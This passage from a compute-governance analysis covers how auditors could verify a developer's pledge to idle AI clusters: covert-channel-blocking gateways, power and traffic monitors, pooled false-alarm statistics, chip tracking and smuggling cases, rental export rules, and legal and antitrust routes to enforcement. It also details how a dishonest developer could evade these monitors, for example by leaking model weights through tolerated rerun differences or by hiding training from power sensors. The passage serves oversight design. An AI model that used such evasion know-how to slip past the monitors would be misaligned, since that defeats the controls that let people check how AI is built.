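2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's address label that could carry a hidden message. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry one either.
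3. It calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of the contents, so that the developer can't swap them later. The auditor receives only the hashes, and the developer has to keep the data.
4. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random. The developer submits the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared job and checks that it gives the same output.

The two sides don't need to trust the same processor. Simple glass splitters in the fibre give each side a copy of the light signal, so the developer can confirm that the auditor receives only hashes. When the gateway needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them, and neither can control the result.

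The gateway would make it hard to take a secretly trained model out of the building. It wouldn't prevent the training, and a developer could keep the new model inside South until the pledge expired. The gateway also couldn't stop a slow leak through the model's answers. Reruns don't always match exactly, and a dishonest developer could use the tolerated differences to carry about 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate a worst case of 40 megabits a second for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. South, at 125 million tokens a second, would leak up to 12.5 megabits a second, so the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model could get out in about 15 days. Making inference exactly repeatable would close most of this leak.

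Nobody has built the gateway yet. A software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a single typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Engineers have separately built the main components to run at full speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to need a few months for a demonstration, starting with a single server. Security specialists would then have to test the gateway by attacking it. The site would also need physical monitoring to ensure no other channel exists, such as a hidden radio or a signal sent through the power lines. The group is also working on taps inside the cluster, which could capture the data the chips exchange while they calculate.

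### What happens to false alarms at scale

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds rare. But if each of 400,000 chips raised alarms at that rate, there would be

400,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 45,000 false alarms an hour.

At the upper limit for live inference, which is 6.3 an hour per chip, there would be 2.5 million. No inspectorate could investigate each one, so an auditor has to pool the evidence from many chips.

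Suppose South consists of 250,000 H100s, and at any moment the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. The auditor then expects 2,500 flagged chips. If false alarms on different chips are independent, the number will usually stay within about 50 of that, because its standard deviation is

√(250,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 50.

The auditor could ignore individual alarms and investigate only when their total passes 2,750, which is five standard deviations above normal. With a check every five minutes, chance alone would cause that about once in several decades. Hidden training on 1,000 chips, or 0.4% of the cluster, would raise the total to about 3,500, so the auditor would easily detect it even though most individual alarms would be false.

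A site-wide power meter does this pooling physically. When N chips train in step, their power swings add up to N times the swing of one chip, while their independent random fluctuations add up to only √N times those of one chip. With 10,000 chips, the signal is 10,000 times as large, but the noise is only 100 times as large.

Pooling measurements over time also helps. Kimpson and colleagues combined a full day of five-minute windows, setting the threshold so that about one day of honest use in 1,000 would cause a false alarm. This caught 87% of runs with the strongest disguise, although most of their windows looked legitimate. The other 13% were hard to detect in nearly every window, so watching longer would not have helped for many of them. Pooling also does little to detect work that lasts only a few minutes.

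### When the errors are shared

All of this assumes that false alarms are independent, but in a real cluster they wouldn't be, because thousands of chips run the same software, serve the same model and share the same cooling. In Kimpson's tests, a monitor that had learned decode from a single session flagged 29% of the decode recorded on other days. If the developer updated its serving software, or many customers started sending long documents on the same morning, a large part of South could look suspicious at once.

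Even a slight connection between the chips makes a big difference. Suppose the correlation between any two chips' false alarms is ρ. Then N chips provide only as much information as

N ÷ (1 + ρ(N − 1))

independent ones. With ρ = 0.001, South's 250,000 chips are worth about 1,000. The standard deviation grows from 50 to about 790, and the auditor has to allow about 6,400 alarms before acting. Hidden training on fewer than about 4,000 chips could then go unnoticed. More chips would hardly help, because with this ρ the formula never gives more than 1,000, however large N is.

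Whether that is acceptable depends on the limit. Training on 4,000 H100s for the whole year would cut about three days from the delay the invented pledge creates. The same chips would take about a week to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level banned by MIRI's draft treaty.

The best remedy is to combine sensors that fail for different reasons. A software update might change the current into every chip, but it wouldn't normally create terabytes of new traffic between racks. If both readings change together, an innocent explanation is much less likely. The auditor can also record permitted work over many days and compare each alarm with the developer's log of updates. Kimpson suggests treating an alarm as nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly, as a reason to investigate but not proof of a violation. At South, the investigation would start with reruns of the jobs declared for the flagged chips.

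### From the laboratory to a working data centre

The experiments of 2026 show that training leaves a recognisable trace and that hiding it usually costs the developer a good deal of speed or extra compute. Their conditions were far simpler than South's:

| Study | What they tested | What a working site still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Telemetry from up to eight Nvidia GPUs at once | Protected readings, tests on large clusters and other makers' chips |
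| *Workload Identification* | Current into one H200, for five seconds at a time | Tests with decode and on other chips |
| Kimpson | Current into one H200 running a small model | Weeks of varied live inference, with many models |
| Kimpson and colleagues (rhythm) | Simulated site power | Readings from a real site |
| Kimpson and colleagues (energy) | Single A100s, using the chip's own power counter | An outside meter, and a formula for many chips |
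| Cankaya and colleagues | A design and a software simulation | A working gateway |

Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the trillion-parameter model in the example, and it ran on one chip. Frontier models run on many chips at once, and the data those chips exchange may make training easier to recognise. Running at that scale also makes the permitted work more varied. An operator that serves several models, fine-tunes them for customers and runs safety tests would have to declare and record each kind of work. South's permitted fine-tuning is especially difficult because it is real training, so a monitor should flag it. The developer could confine it to a few marked racks, where the auditor would check how much training takes place instead of whether any does.

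To protect the sensors on site, the auditor should also own them, seal them and receive their signals directly. The sensors have to cover every power feed, including generators and batteries. A few hundred probes measuring single chips would be enough to sample South if the developer didn't know where they were. But a clamp on a cable is easy to see, and a dishonest developer would keep hidden work away from it, so inspectors would have to move the probes without notice or fit them everywhere.

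For a 12-month pledge, an auditor could use power meters at North straight away. At South, a site meter that takes several readings a second and byte counters between racks look like the best value, with chip probes to follow up alarms. Before the pledge, the developer should run a trial with training jobs of known sizes on part of South while the rest serves customers, so the auditor can find the smallest job the sensors detect. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real multi-chip training with an outside meter but don't yet have the equipment. A developer that wants others to believe its pledge could lend them some.

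## Finding training capacity that is not on the list

The meters and audits at North and South cover only machines that the developer has declared. A model trained in some other building would leave no trace at either site. The invented pledge has no compute cap, so the developer can add machines openly and has no reason to hide such a building. A cap would create a reason, and auditors would then also have to look for undeclared compute, which is capacity that a developer can use but has not put on the list.

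### How much hidden capacity would matter

Auditors can't find every chip, so they need to know how many missed chips would be enough for a large training run. Fithian, of the hardwired pause proposal, estimated that GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If each chip was 2.5 times as fast as an H100, like the GB200s in Memphis, the run used about 250,000 H100-equivalents. A developer could repeat it over a full year with 83,000 to 125,000 H100-equivalents.

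In the example, hidden machines would add to the 200,000 H100-equivalents that the pledge leaves for research. At 3.25 months for each halving of research compute, the delay that remains is

3.25 × log₂(500,000 ÷ (200,000 + hidden H100-equivalents)) months.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Delay that remains | Time to repeat Astra's run on hidden machines alone | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
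| 0 | 4.3 months | – | – |
| 1,000 | 4.3 months | 83–125 years | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 4.1 months | 8–13 years | 3 days |
| 50,000 | 3.3 months | 20–30 months | 14 hours |
| 100,000 | 2.4 months | 10–15 months | 7 hours |
| 200,000 | 1.0 month | 5–7.5 months | 3.5 hours |

When the hidden capacity is small, every 1,000 H100-equivalents shortens the delay by about 17 hours. An auditor of the pledge could therefore ignore a forgotten rack and concentrate on anything above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would shorten the delay by a week. Auditors would have to find far smaller sites to enforce MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, or to enforce a ten-year pause as training gets more efficient.

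Ten thousand H100-equivalents are also hard to keep out of a company's accounts. Renting that many would cost about $24 million a month at the price Anthropic pays for the Memphis chips. Fithian told Nautilus that businesses nearly always report purchases of this size to the tax authorities, because they lose large deductions if they don't.

### Where the missing machines could be

| Location | Records that would show it | Other signs |
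|---|---|---|
| Cloud rentals | Cloud companies' bills and customer checks, the developer's payments | More research output than the declared machines can explain |
| Affiliates and partners | Ownership registers, contracts, payrolls | A small company with far more compute than its business needs |
| Foreign sites | Export licences, import records, electricity contracts | Satellite and heat images |
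| Smuggled chips | Chip registry, conflicting trade statistics | Chips missing at an inspection |
| Undeclared buildings | Building permits, grid connections, orders for cooling equipment | Construction work, heat |
| Many small clusters | Chip purchases, leases, payrolls | Reports from staff |

Cloud companies already hold the best evidence about rentals. For billing and maintenance, they record which chips a customer uses, for how many hours, how the chips are connected and how much power they draw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now, but each company sees only its own customers. A developer could rent 5,000 H100s from each of ten companies without looking unusual to any of them. The same paper describes a proposal in which each provider adds up a customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at a set fraction of the legal limit, without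 reading the customer's data or code, but somebody would still have to combine the totals from different providers. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) expect in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that a run divided among several providers would be hard to detect if they don't share this information. An auditor inside the developer can also look for payments to cloud companies that are not on the list.

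It can be unclear whether an affiliate's machines count towards a developer's limit. Suppose the developer owns 40% of a start-up that rents 50,000 H100-equivalents, trains a model and licenses it to the developer. American export controls have faced the same problem, and a rule of September 2025 extended trade restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on certain blacklists. The Commerce Department suspended the rule for a year six weeks later, after trade negotiations with China, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). A 50% threshold is easy to check, but it would miss the start-up, as well as an independent contractor that trained models to order. A limit on a developer would work better if it counted any machines that produce models, training data or experimental results for that developer, whoever owns them. The auditor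 could then look for shared engineers and transfers of large files, as well as checking share registers.

### Following chips from the factory

A search for secret buildings starts with the whole world, whereas a search for missing chips can start at a few factories. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend relying mainly on tracking chips. They add that covert data centres may be hard to detect and that several sites can work together as one. A tracking system would work roughly like this:

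1. The manufacturer gives a registry the serial number and buyer of every accelerator that leaves the factory.
2. Owners declare the chips they already have, and inspectors count them.
3. Owners report every sale, move and scrapping.
4. Cameras and repeat visits check that the chips stay where the registry places them.
5. When chips go missing, investigators start with the last recorded owner.

The first step is practical because the industry is concentrated. Fithian notes that a single Dutch company makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. But whoever runs the registry also has to know whom a factory is really working for. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that China has illicitly had millions of chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of Nvidia's chips.

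Remote location checks could reduce the number of visits. A server at a known place sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the number came from at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. The weak point, as Scher and Thiergart explain, is that anyone who extracts the key can answer from another computer while the chip is somewhere else.

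Nvidia offers customers optional software that can indicate which country a chip is operating in. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the company opposes the proposed Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory. Congress may include the act in the defence bill it expects to pass in December 2026.

Location checks would reveal little about an idle cluster like North, because a chip without power can't reply. If someone removed 10,000 of North's chips and installed them elsewhere without a network connection, the registry would still receive no replies, just as before the move. Inspectors have to count an idle cluster's chips in person, or seal the racks and watch the doors.

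### What chip smuggling shows about enforcement

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so there are four years of evidence on how well a government can control where chips go. An April 2026 study for Epoch AI estimated that the capacity smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, as Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports. Even the low end is more than the 200,000 that the invented developer keeps for research, though the smuggled chips are presumably split among many buyers.

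Other estimates use different units and periods. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Nanos, Patel and Sherman wrote in *No Red Flags* (December 2026) that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, that is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is near the top of Epoch AI's range but includes another year of smuggling.

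Nanos and his co-authors, who work at SemiAnalysis, infer smuggling because factories ship more GPUs than data centres outside China appear to have installed. Trade statistics support this inference. China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China, because China records where a machine was made and Taiwan records where it was first shipped. The figures include ordinary servers, which China can buy freely, but servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price typical of AI machines. This is good evidence that many AI chips took indirect routes, but it doesn't identify who has them.

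Documents can identify buyers, but they reveal only a tiny part of the smuggling trade. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. If a smuggled H100-equivalent costs $25,000, the chips in Epoch AI's central estimate are worth $16.5 billion, more than a thousand times as much. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes what made the shipments suspicious, including missing weights and freight costs, unusually round values, and one Hong Kong company that traded $8.7 million of chips in one day.

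Prosecutors have found larger cases:

- **Hao Global.** This Houston company and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*.
- **Super Micro.** In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to this server maker, including a co-founder. They say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that at least $510 million of these went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.
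- **Earthmade Computer.** In October 2026, the Justice Department announced the arrest of this company's owner over servers worth more than $300 million. It alleges that they went to China in 2023 and 2024 through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, with false papers about the final users.
- **The Taiwanese case.** Authorities in Taiwan accuse nine people of arranging to export 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, with Japan as the declared destination. Of these, 74 reached China.

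No court has yet convicted anyone in the last three cases. If the allegations are true, the Super Micro case shows that auditors can't rely on labels alone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, the accused showed inspectors substitute servers and moved identification labels onto them. Inspectors who only read labels would have counted the right number of machines. To detect the substitution, they would need to switch on a random sample and have each chip prove its identity electronically.

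The cases also took a long time. Charges followed the alleged Super Micro shipments by about ten months, and the Earthmade arrest by roughly two years. Investigators probably knew earlier, but other companies deciding whether to keep their own clusters idle would not have. A 12-month pledge could end before anyone outside the investigation heard of a violation.

A trained model can also contain evidence of the chips used to train it. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed models that Chinese companies had released for download. He found that their weights reflect the configuration of the training chips, and that prominent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot show signs of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. Fernholz cautions in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that this doesn't prove smuggling, because the chips could have been in a data centre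 abroad. Such traces would be stronger evidence against a developer that claimed to have declared all its clusters. If an auditor found traces of a chip type in a new model, but every declared cluster with those chips had been idle during training, the developer would have to explain where it trained the model. However, the test is new, and a developer that keeps its weights private would have to let the auditor run it.

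### The American rule on rented chips

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. The investor Stephen Wu wrote in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) that American controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". The November 2026 rule is the first serious attempt to control who uses the chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said when announcing it that renting in third countries must not become a way around the limits on shipments.

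Suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre outside the United States that gives companies with headquarters in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". An H100 scores 15,840 on this measure, as it does in MIRI's draft treaty, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s.

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform 10^24 FLOP in 38 days and 10^25 in a little over a year. A company would need more than 260 rentals of this size to match the 200,000 research chips in the running example. A rule that let cloud companies leave rentals of up to 760 H100s unreported would be strict enough for the invented pledge, since one such rental shortens the delay by about 13 hours.

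Several details of the rule would be useful in any limit on a developer's compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres together if they share work, and that it applies when a data centre changes customers after the chips have arrived. Suppliers are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a refusal to answer as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping anything. The rule also applies beyond the customer who signs the contract. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it covers firms that train or provide models for a restricted company. These could include the invented developer's 40% affiliate,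 which could have escaped an ownership test.

The rule's largest gap is that it doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company may still rent machines in Virginia. McGuire expects much of the business to move to American data centres unless the Commerce Department closes the gap. He also expects smugglers to move out of the five countries for which the rule adds licence requirements (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). He wants the US government to see every purchase of AI chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, anywhere in the world. Domestic coverage would matter even more for a US law capping American developers, since most of the machines they could rent are in the United States.

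"Commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest content such as social media videos, are also exempt, but the chips that run them can also train language models. ChinaTalk points out that the largest Chinese-linked sites in Malaysia belong to DayOne, which gets 69% of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If officials interpret the exemption broadly, much of China's rented capacity could remain available, and inspectors would have to check what runs on it. Confining South to its products poses the same problem, but here the inspectors would have to work abroad.

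Lawyers also doubt that BIS has the authority to do all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to such services, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A data centre that loses business might therefore challenge the rule in court.

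Enforcement is the biggest uncertainty. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but the Commerce Department has to apply it, and ChinaTalk reports accusations that the department's head had stalled earlier action on smuggling. Officials will decide licences case by case, without published criteria, and existing providers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. BIS has threatened penalties such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), but it is too early to tell whether it will impose them.

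Even so, the rule affected business within days. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reported that banks began to reconsider a loan for Nvidia chips that a Singapore company planned to rent to ByteDance. Chinese companies were looking for capacity in America and Europe through local firms without obvious Chinese ties, but people in the industry expected that clusters large enough to train new models would be hard to find this way. This fits a general pattern in which hiding capacity is easy on a small scale but harder on a large one, because it then requires partners, lenders and landlords who all have something to lose.

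Nobody knows exactly how much computing power the rule could take away. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that rentals supplied more than a third of China's compute. In November, using a new model, it put the share at about a fifth. Its April analysis, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated the country's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Two methods gave nearly the same figure, but ChinaTalk was confident in it only to within a factor of ten, mainly because rentals and smuggling are poorly documented. A government can't tell how well a limit is working if it doesn't know how much capacity existed before it, and ChinaTalk argues that compulsory customer checks by cloud companies would be worthwhile for that reason alone.

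### Intelligence and short-notice inspections

Registries and customer checks work best on companies that obey the law. For those that don't, states have older methods, such as satellite images, informants, intercepted communications and financial investigations. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable when nobody hides them. Hidden compute starts to matter for the pledge at that same level. Commercial images and public permits could be enough for a private auditor to find sites of that size. A state that is trying to hide a site can make it much harder to find, so a treaty needs intelligence services too.

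Governments rarely explain how they know something, which limits how much intelligence can support an agreement. Kratsios cited intelligence sources when he said that Moonshot had used restricted chips, but others could not examine the evidence. Inspections solve part of this problem, because inspectors can follow a secret tip to a site and make their findings public. Under a nuclear arms treaty that took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. The invented pledge could give the other signatories the right to send the auditor to a few unlisted addresses, including those of partners that agreed to this in advance.

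Some governments that have collected few records may also start to collect more. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An auditor could compare those figures with the capacity abroad that the developer listed.

### Training spread over many sites

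Hidden capacity can be spread across several sites. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper for MIRI, Rahman (2026) concludes that thresholds based on cluster size alone, including MIRI's own limit of 16 H100-equivalents, can't be relied on to stop large training runs.

Rahman proposes keeping the thresholds and adding other measures. He would base registration on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. A chip registry with location checks would make it harder to gather the hardware, and investigators could look for unexplained purchases the way they look for money laundering. A dispersed operation also has more potential whistleblowers, because it needs people to install and repair machines at every site. Inspecting one site can expose the others, although Rahman advises coordinating visits across a suspected network. He rates the registry as highly effective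 against companies and other private groups but only moderately effective against states, which can control their own records and silence their own staff. Chips already in use lack much of the hardware needed for automatic location checks, so the registry would depend on reports and visits for several years.

Kryś and colleagues think compute is just as important when training is dispersed. Training in many places still takes a great many chips, and developers with more of them keep their advantage, so export controls remain useful. Other people expect dispersed training to eventually defeat every limit on compute, because the case for limits has always relied on large, conspicuous buildings that a government can find and switch off. Kryś and colleagues agree that dispersal weakens both detection and the ability to shut a model down, especially if volunteers contribute machines and nobody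 is in charge.

Dispersal weakens a cap on the size of a single cluster the most. A cap on the developer's total capacity is more robust, because 50,000 hidden chips count against it whether they are in one building or 500, and the developer has to buy or rent every one of them. Dispersal is probably a minor risk for a one-year pledge by a large company with auditors in its offices, but it is a much greater risk for a long treaty with a low limit.

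The starting date of a chip registry matters for such a treaty. Inspectors can follow a new chip from the factory, but the millions sold before anyone kept track will stay useful for years, and some have already been resold through companies that no longer exist. States could start counting chips now, before they agree on any limit, and would lose little if they never agreed on one.

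## Making the commitment binding

If an auditor found that the invented developer had secretly run North for a month, nobody would have to do anything about it. The pledge sets no penalty and gives no one the right to go to court. The developer could apologise and switch North off, or announce that circumstances had changed and keep it running.

A promise is binding only if someone other than the developer can enforce it. A limit on clusters could take seven main legal forms. The times below are rough estimates for the United States.

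| Form | Who can act | How fast | If the developer disputes the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Critics and customers, or regulators and investors if it was deceptive | Days for criticism, years for a lawsuit | The developer decides for itself |
| Private contract | The other party | Weeks for an emergency ruling, a year or more for a final one | An arbitrator or court decides |
| Agreement among firms | The other signatories | As for a contract | The developer can also argue that the agreement is illegal |
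| Court order or settlement | The court, at the request of whoever won the order | Days to weeks | A judge holds a hearing on contempt of court |
| Licence condition | The licensing agency | Hours to days | The developer usually has to stop first and appeal later |
| Statute | The agency it names, sometimes private plaintiffs too | Hours for an emergency order, years for a large fine | The agency reviews its decision, then a court does |
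| Treaty | Other governments | Months | Governments negotiate, retaliate or withdraw |

A licence condition would be among the fastest ways to make the commitment binding, but no American law yet requires a licence to train a model or run a cluster. A treaty binds governments, so each country would still need a domestic law to bind its developers.

### Earlier promises about compute

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. By then, the team's two leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

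The promise would have been hard to enforce even in court. It set no yearly amount, so OpenAI could have left most of it until the fourth year. It was also based on the compute OpenAI had in 2023, while the company kept growing. If the hypothetical developer promised a fifth of its present 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and then grew 2.6-fold a year, those 200,000 would be 0.4% of its capacity four years later.

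Some companies attach conditions to their promises that let them back out. Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* cites OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, which allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's first slowdown pledge applied only if every rival did the same. Anthropic's pretraining delay doesn't depend on rivals, but it ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress.

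The law covers some broken pledges. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. But investors can recover only their own losses. If a month of secret training gave the developer a better model, its shares might rise, leaving investors with no losses to recover.

A developer could strengthen its pledge by writing it into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires it to publish. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to follow that framework. But the developer can revise the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

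A contract gives at least one other party the right to sue. The best-known contract that limits compute is the agreement Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025. It allowed Microsoft, alone or with other partners, to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most valuable work. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared that AGI had arrived, its models had to stay below certain compute thresholds. The companies didn't publish the thresholds, but said they were well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

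So the limit left Microsoft plenty of room, and it applied only to models built with OpenAI's technology. It was meant to protect OpenAI's business, and OpenAI could waive it whenever it wanted. The agreement also had an independent panel of experts verify any declaration that AGI had arrived. That feature is worth copying, and a contract about North could name a similar panel to decide whether a breach had occurred.

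The developer should sign such a contract with somebody who would enforce it. A bank that finances the developer's chips could make the limit a condition of the loan and demand early repayment after a breach, though it might prefer to keep a profitable customer. A foundation set up to enforce the contract would not have this conflict of interest. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, which many companies use for arbitration, an emergency arbitrator normally decides within 15 days of receiving the case.

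A court order is stronger, because a judge can punish disobedience as contempt. But getting one requires a lawsuit, and somebody would first have to show that the developer had broken a law or a contract. American settlements have already covered AI models. In 2021, the photo app company Everalbum settled with the Federal Trade Commission and agreed to delete the face recognition models it had built with users' photos. The commission also fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. The fine came about 16 months after the investigation began, which is longer than North's pledge lasts.

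### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor check it too, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

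None of the four commitments covers how much compute a company has or how it uses its clusters. A company could keep all four while doubling its training capacity every few months.

The accord also has no legal force. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. The accord's text allows that its steps may later become law.

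In December, officials and the companies agreed on dates. According to Reuters, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee should have met to review compliance. These milestones don't mention compute either, but they could still help with a later limit on clusters, because every signatory will have an outside auditor whose job the parties could extend to checking them.

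### Why a pact among competitors may be illegal

If the leading developers took the next step and agreed that each would idle a cluster, they would risk violating US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to produce less is a classic example. A pact to idle clusters would also limit capacity and restrict innovation, both of which the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) lists among the risky terms in agreements between competitors.

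Courts judge such agreements in two ways. Under the "rule of reason", they weigh the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat some agreements, including bare promises to restrict output, as illegal in themselves (per se), whatever the justification. Holland & Knight, another law firm, writes that the choice between the two decides the outcome for a pacing agreement, and that a safety justification probably wouldn't save one that a court classed as a bare restriction.

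In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected safety as a defence for limiting competition. An engineers' society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price because it feared that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, so the engineers couldn't argue that competition itself was harmful.

If the agreement violates antitrust law, the Justice Department can prosecute the companies and their executives, and customers who paid too much can sue for three times their losses. The signatories could also have trouble enforcing the agreement against each other. If one of them restarted its cluster and the others sued, it could argue that the agreement was illegal and therefore unenforceable.

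The wording and content of the pact matter. Holland & Knight expect a court to view companies more favorably if they invest jointly in safety research but each set their own timetable. An agreement to move machines from research to serving customers would also look better than one to idle North, because it would increase the supply of existing products. It would still restrict innovation, though.

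Nothing in antitrust law stops a developer from slowing down alone. David Sacks made this point in a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and should simply go ahead and slow down, without "pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". Two companies may also slow down at the same time if each decides independently, but each would have to trust the other to keep to the slower pace, with no contract to rely on. A public offer to slow down if rivals do the same is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated some such offers as invitations to collude.

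Amodei has acknowledged the problem and wants the US government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Having officials in the room would not be enough. In 1940, oil companies defended a scheme to buy up surplus petrol by saying that federal officials had known about it and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that only Congress could grant such an exemption. The government could help in several ways:

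- **A review letter.** The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to challenge a planned agreement, but customers and states could still sue.
- **The research venture law.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees qualifying joint ventures the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses. Holland & Knight consider this only partial protection.
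- **The Defense Production Act.** The president can sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence, and participants then have a defence against antitrust claims. Medical suppliers used this in the Covid pandemic to coordinate deliveries. A court might doubt that it covers an agreement to produce less.
- **A new exemption.** Congress could protect a specific kind of agreement, such as one that limits listed clusters for a fixed time under a regulator's supervision.
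- **A direct requirement.** If a statute orders every large developer to idle or restrict machines, they are obeying the law and don't need an agreement.

A direct requirement is the best of these options for limiting clusters, since it also covers companies that would never sign. The developers can legally lobby for it together, because American law protects joint petitions to the government, even by competitors.

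### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters a developer that cares only about money if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach.

At the rent Anthropic pays for the Memphis chips, a month of North is worth about $980 million. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed

$980 million ÷ 0.5 = $1.96 billion.

At the low estimate of North's rent, $0.7 billion a month, the penalty would have to be $1.4 billion. The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. A 90% chance of catching the breach would lower the required penalty to $1.09 billion, while a 10% chance would raise it to $9.8 billion.

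New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. With a 50% chance of detection, the developer would expect to lose $500,000, or about 0.05% of what it gained. The full $1 million pays for 44 minutes of North. Later violations can cost up to $3 million each, so even if a court counted each day of the month as a separate violation, the total would be $88 million. Legislators wrote these fines for missing documents and late incident reports, not for running a forbidden cluster, but a law that limited clusters and copied the amounts would deter hardly anybody.

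Taking away the gain makes the problem easier. If the developer also has to delete everything it trained on North, it keeps the gain only when nobody catches it. The condition becomes

chance of detection × penalty > chance of escape × gain,

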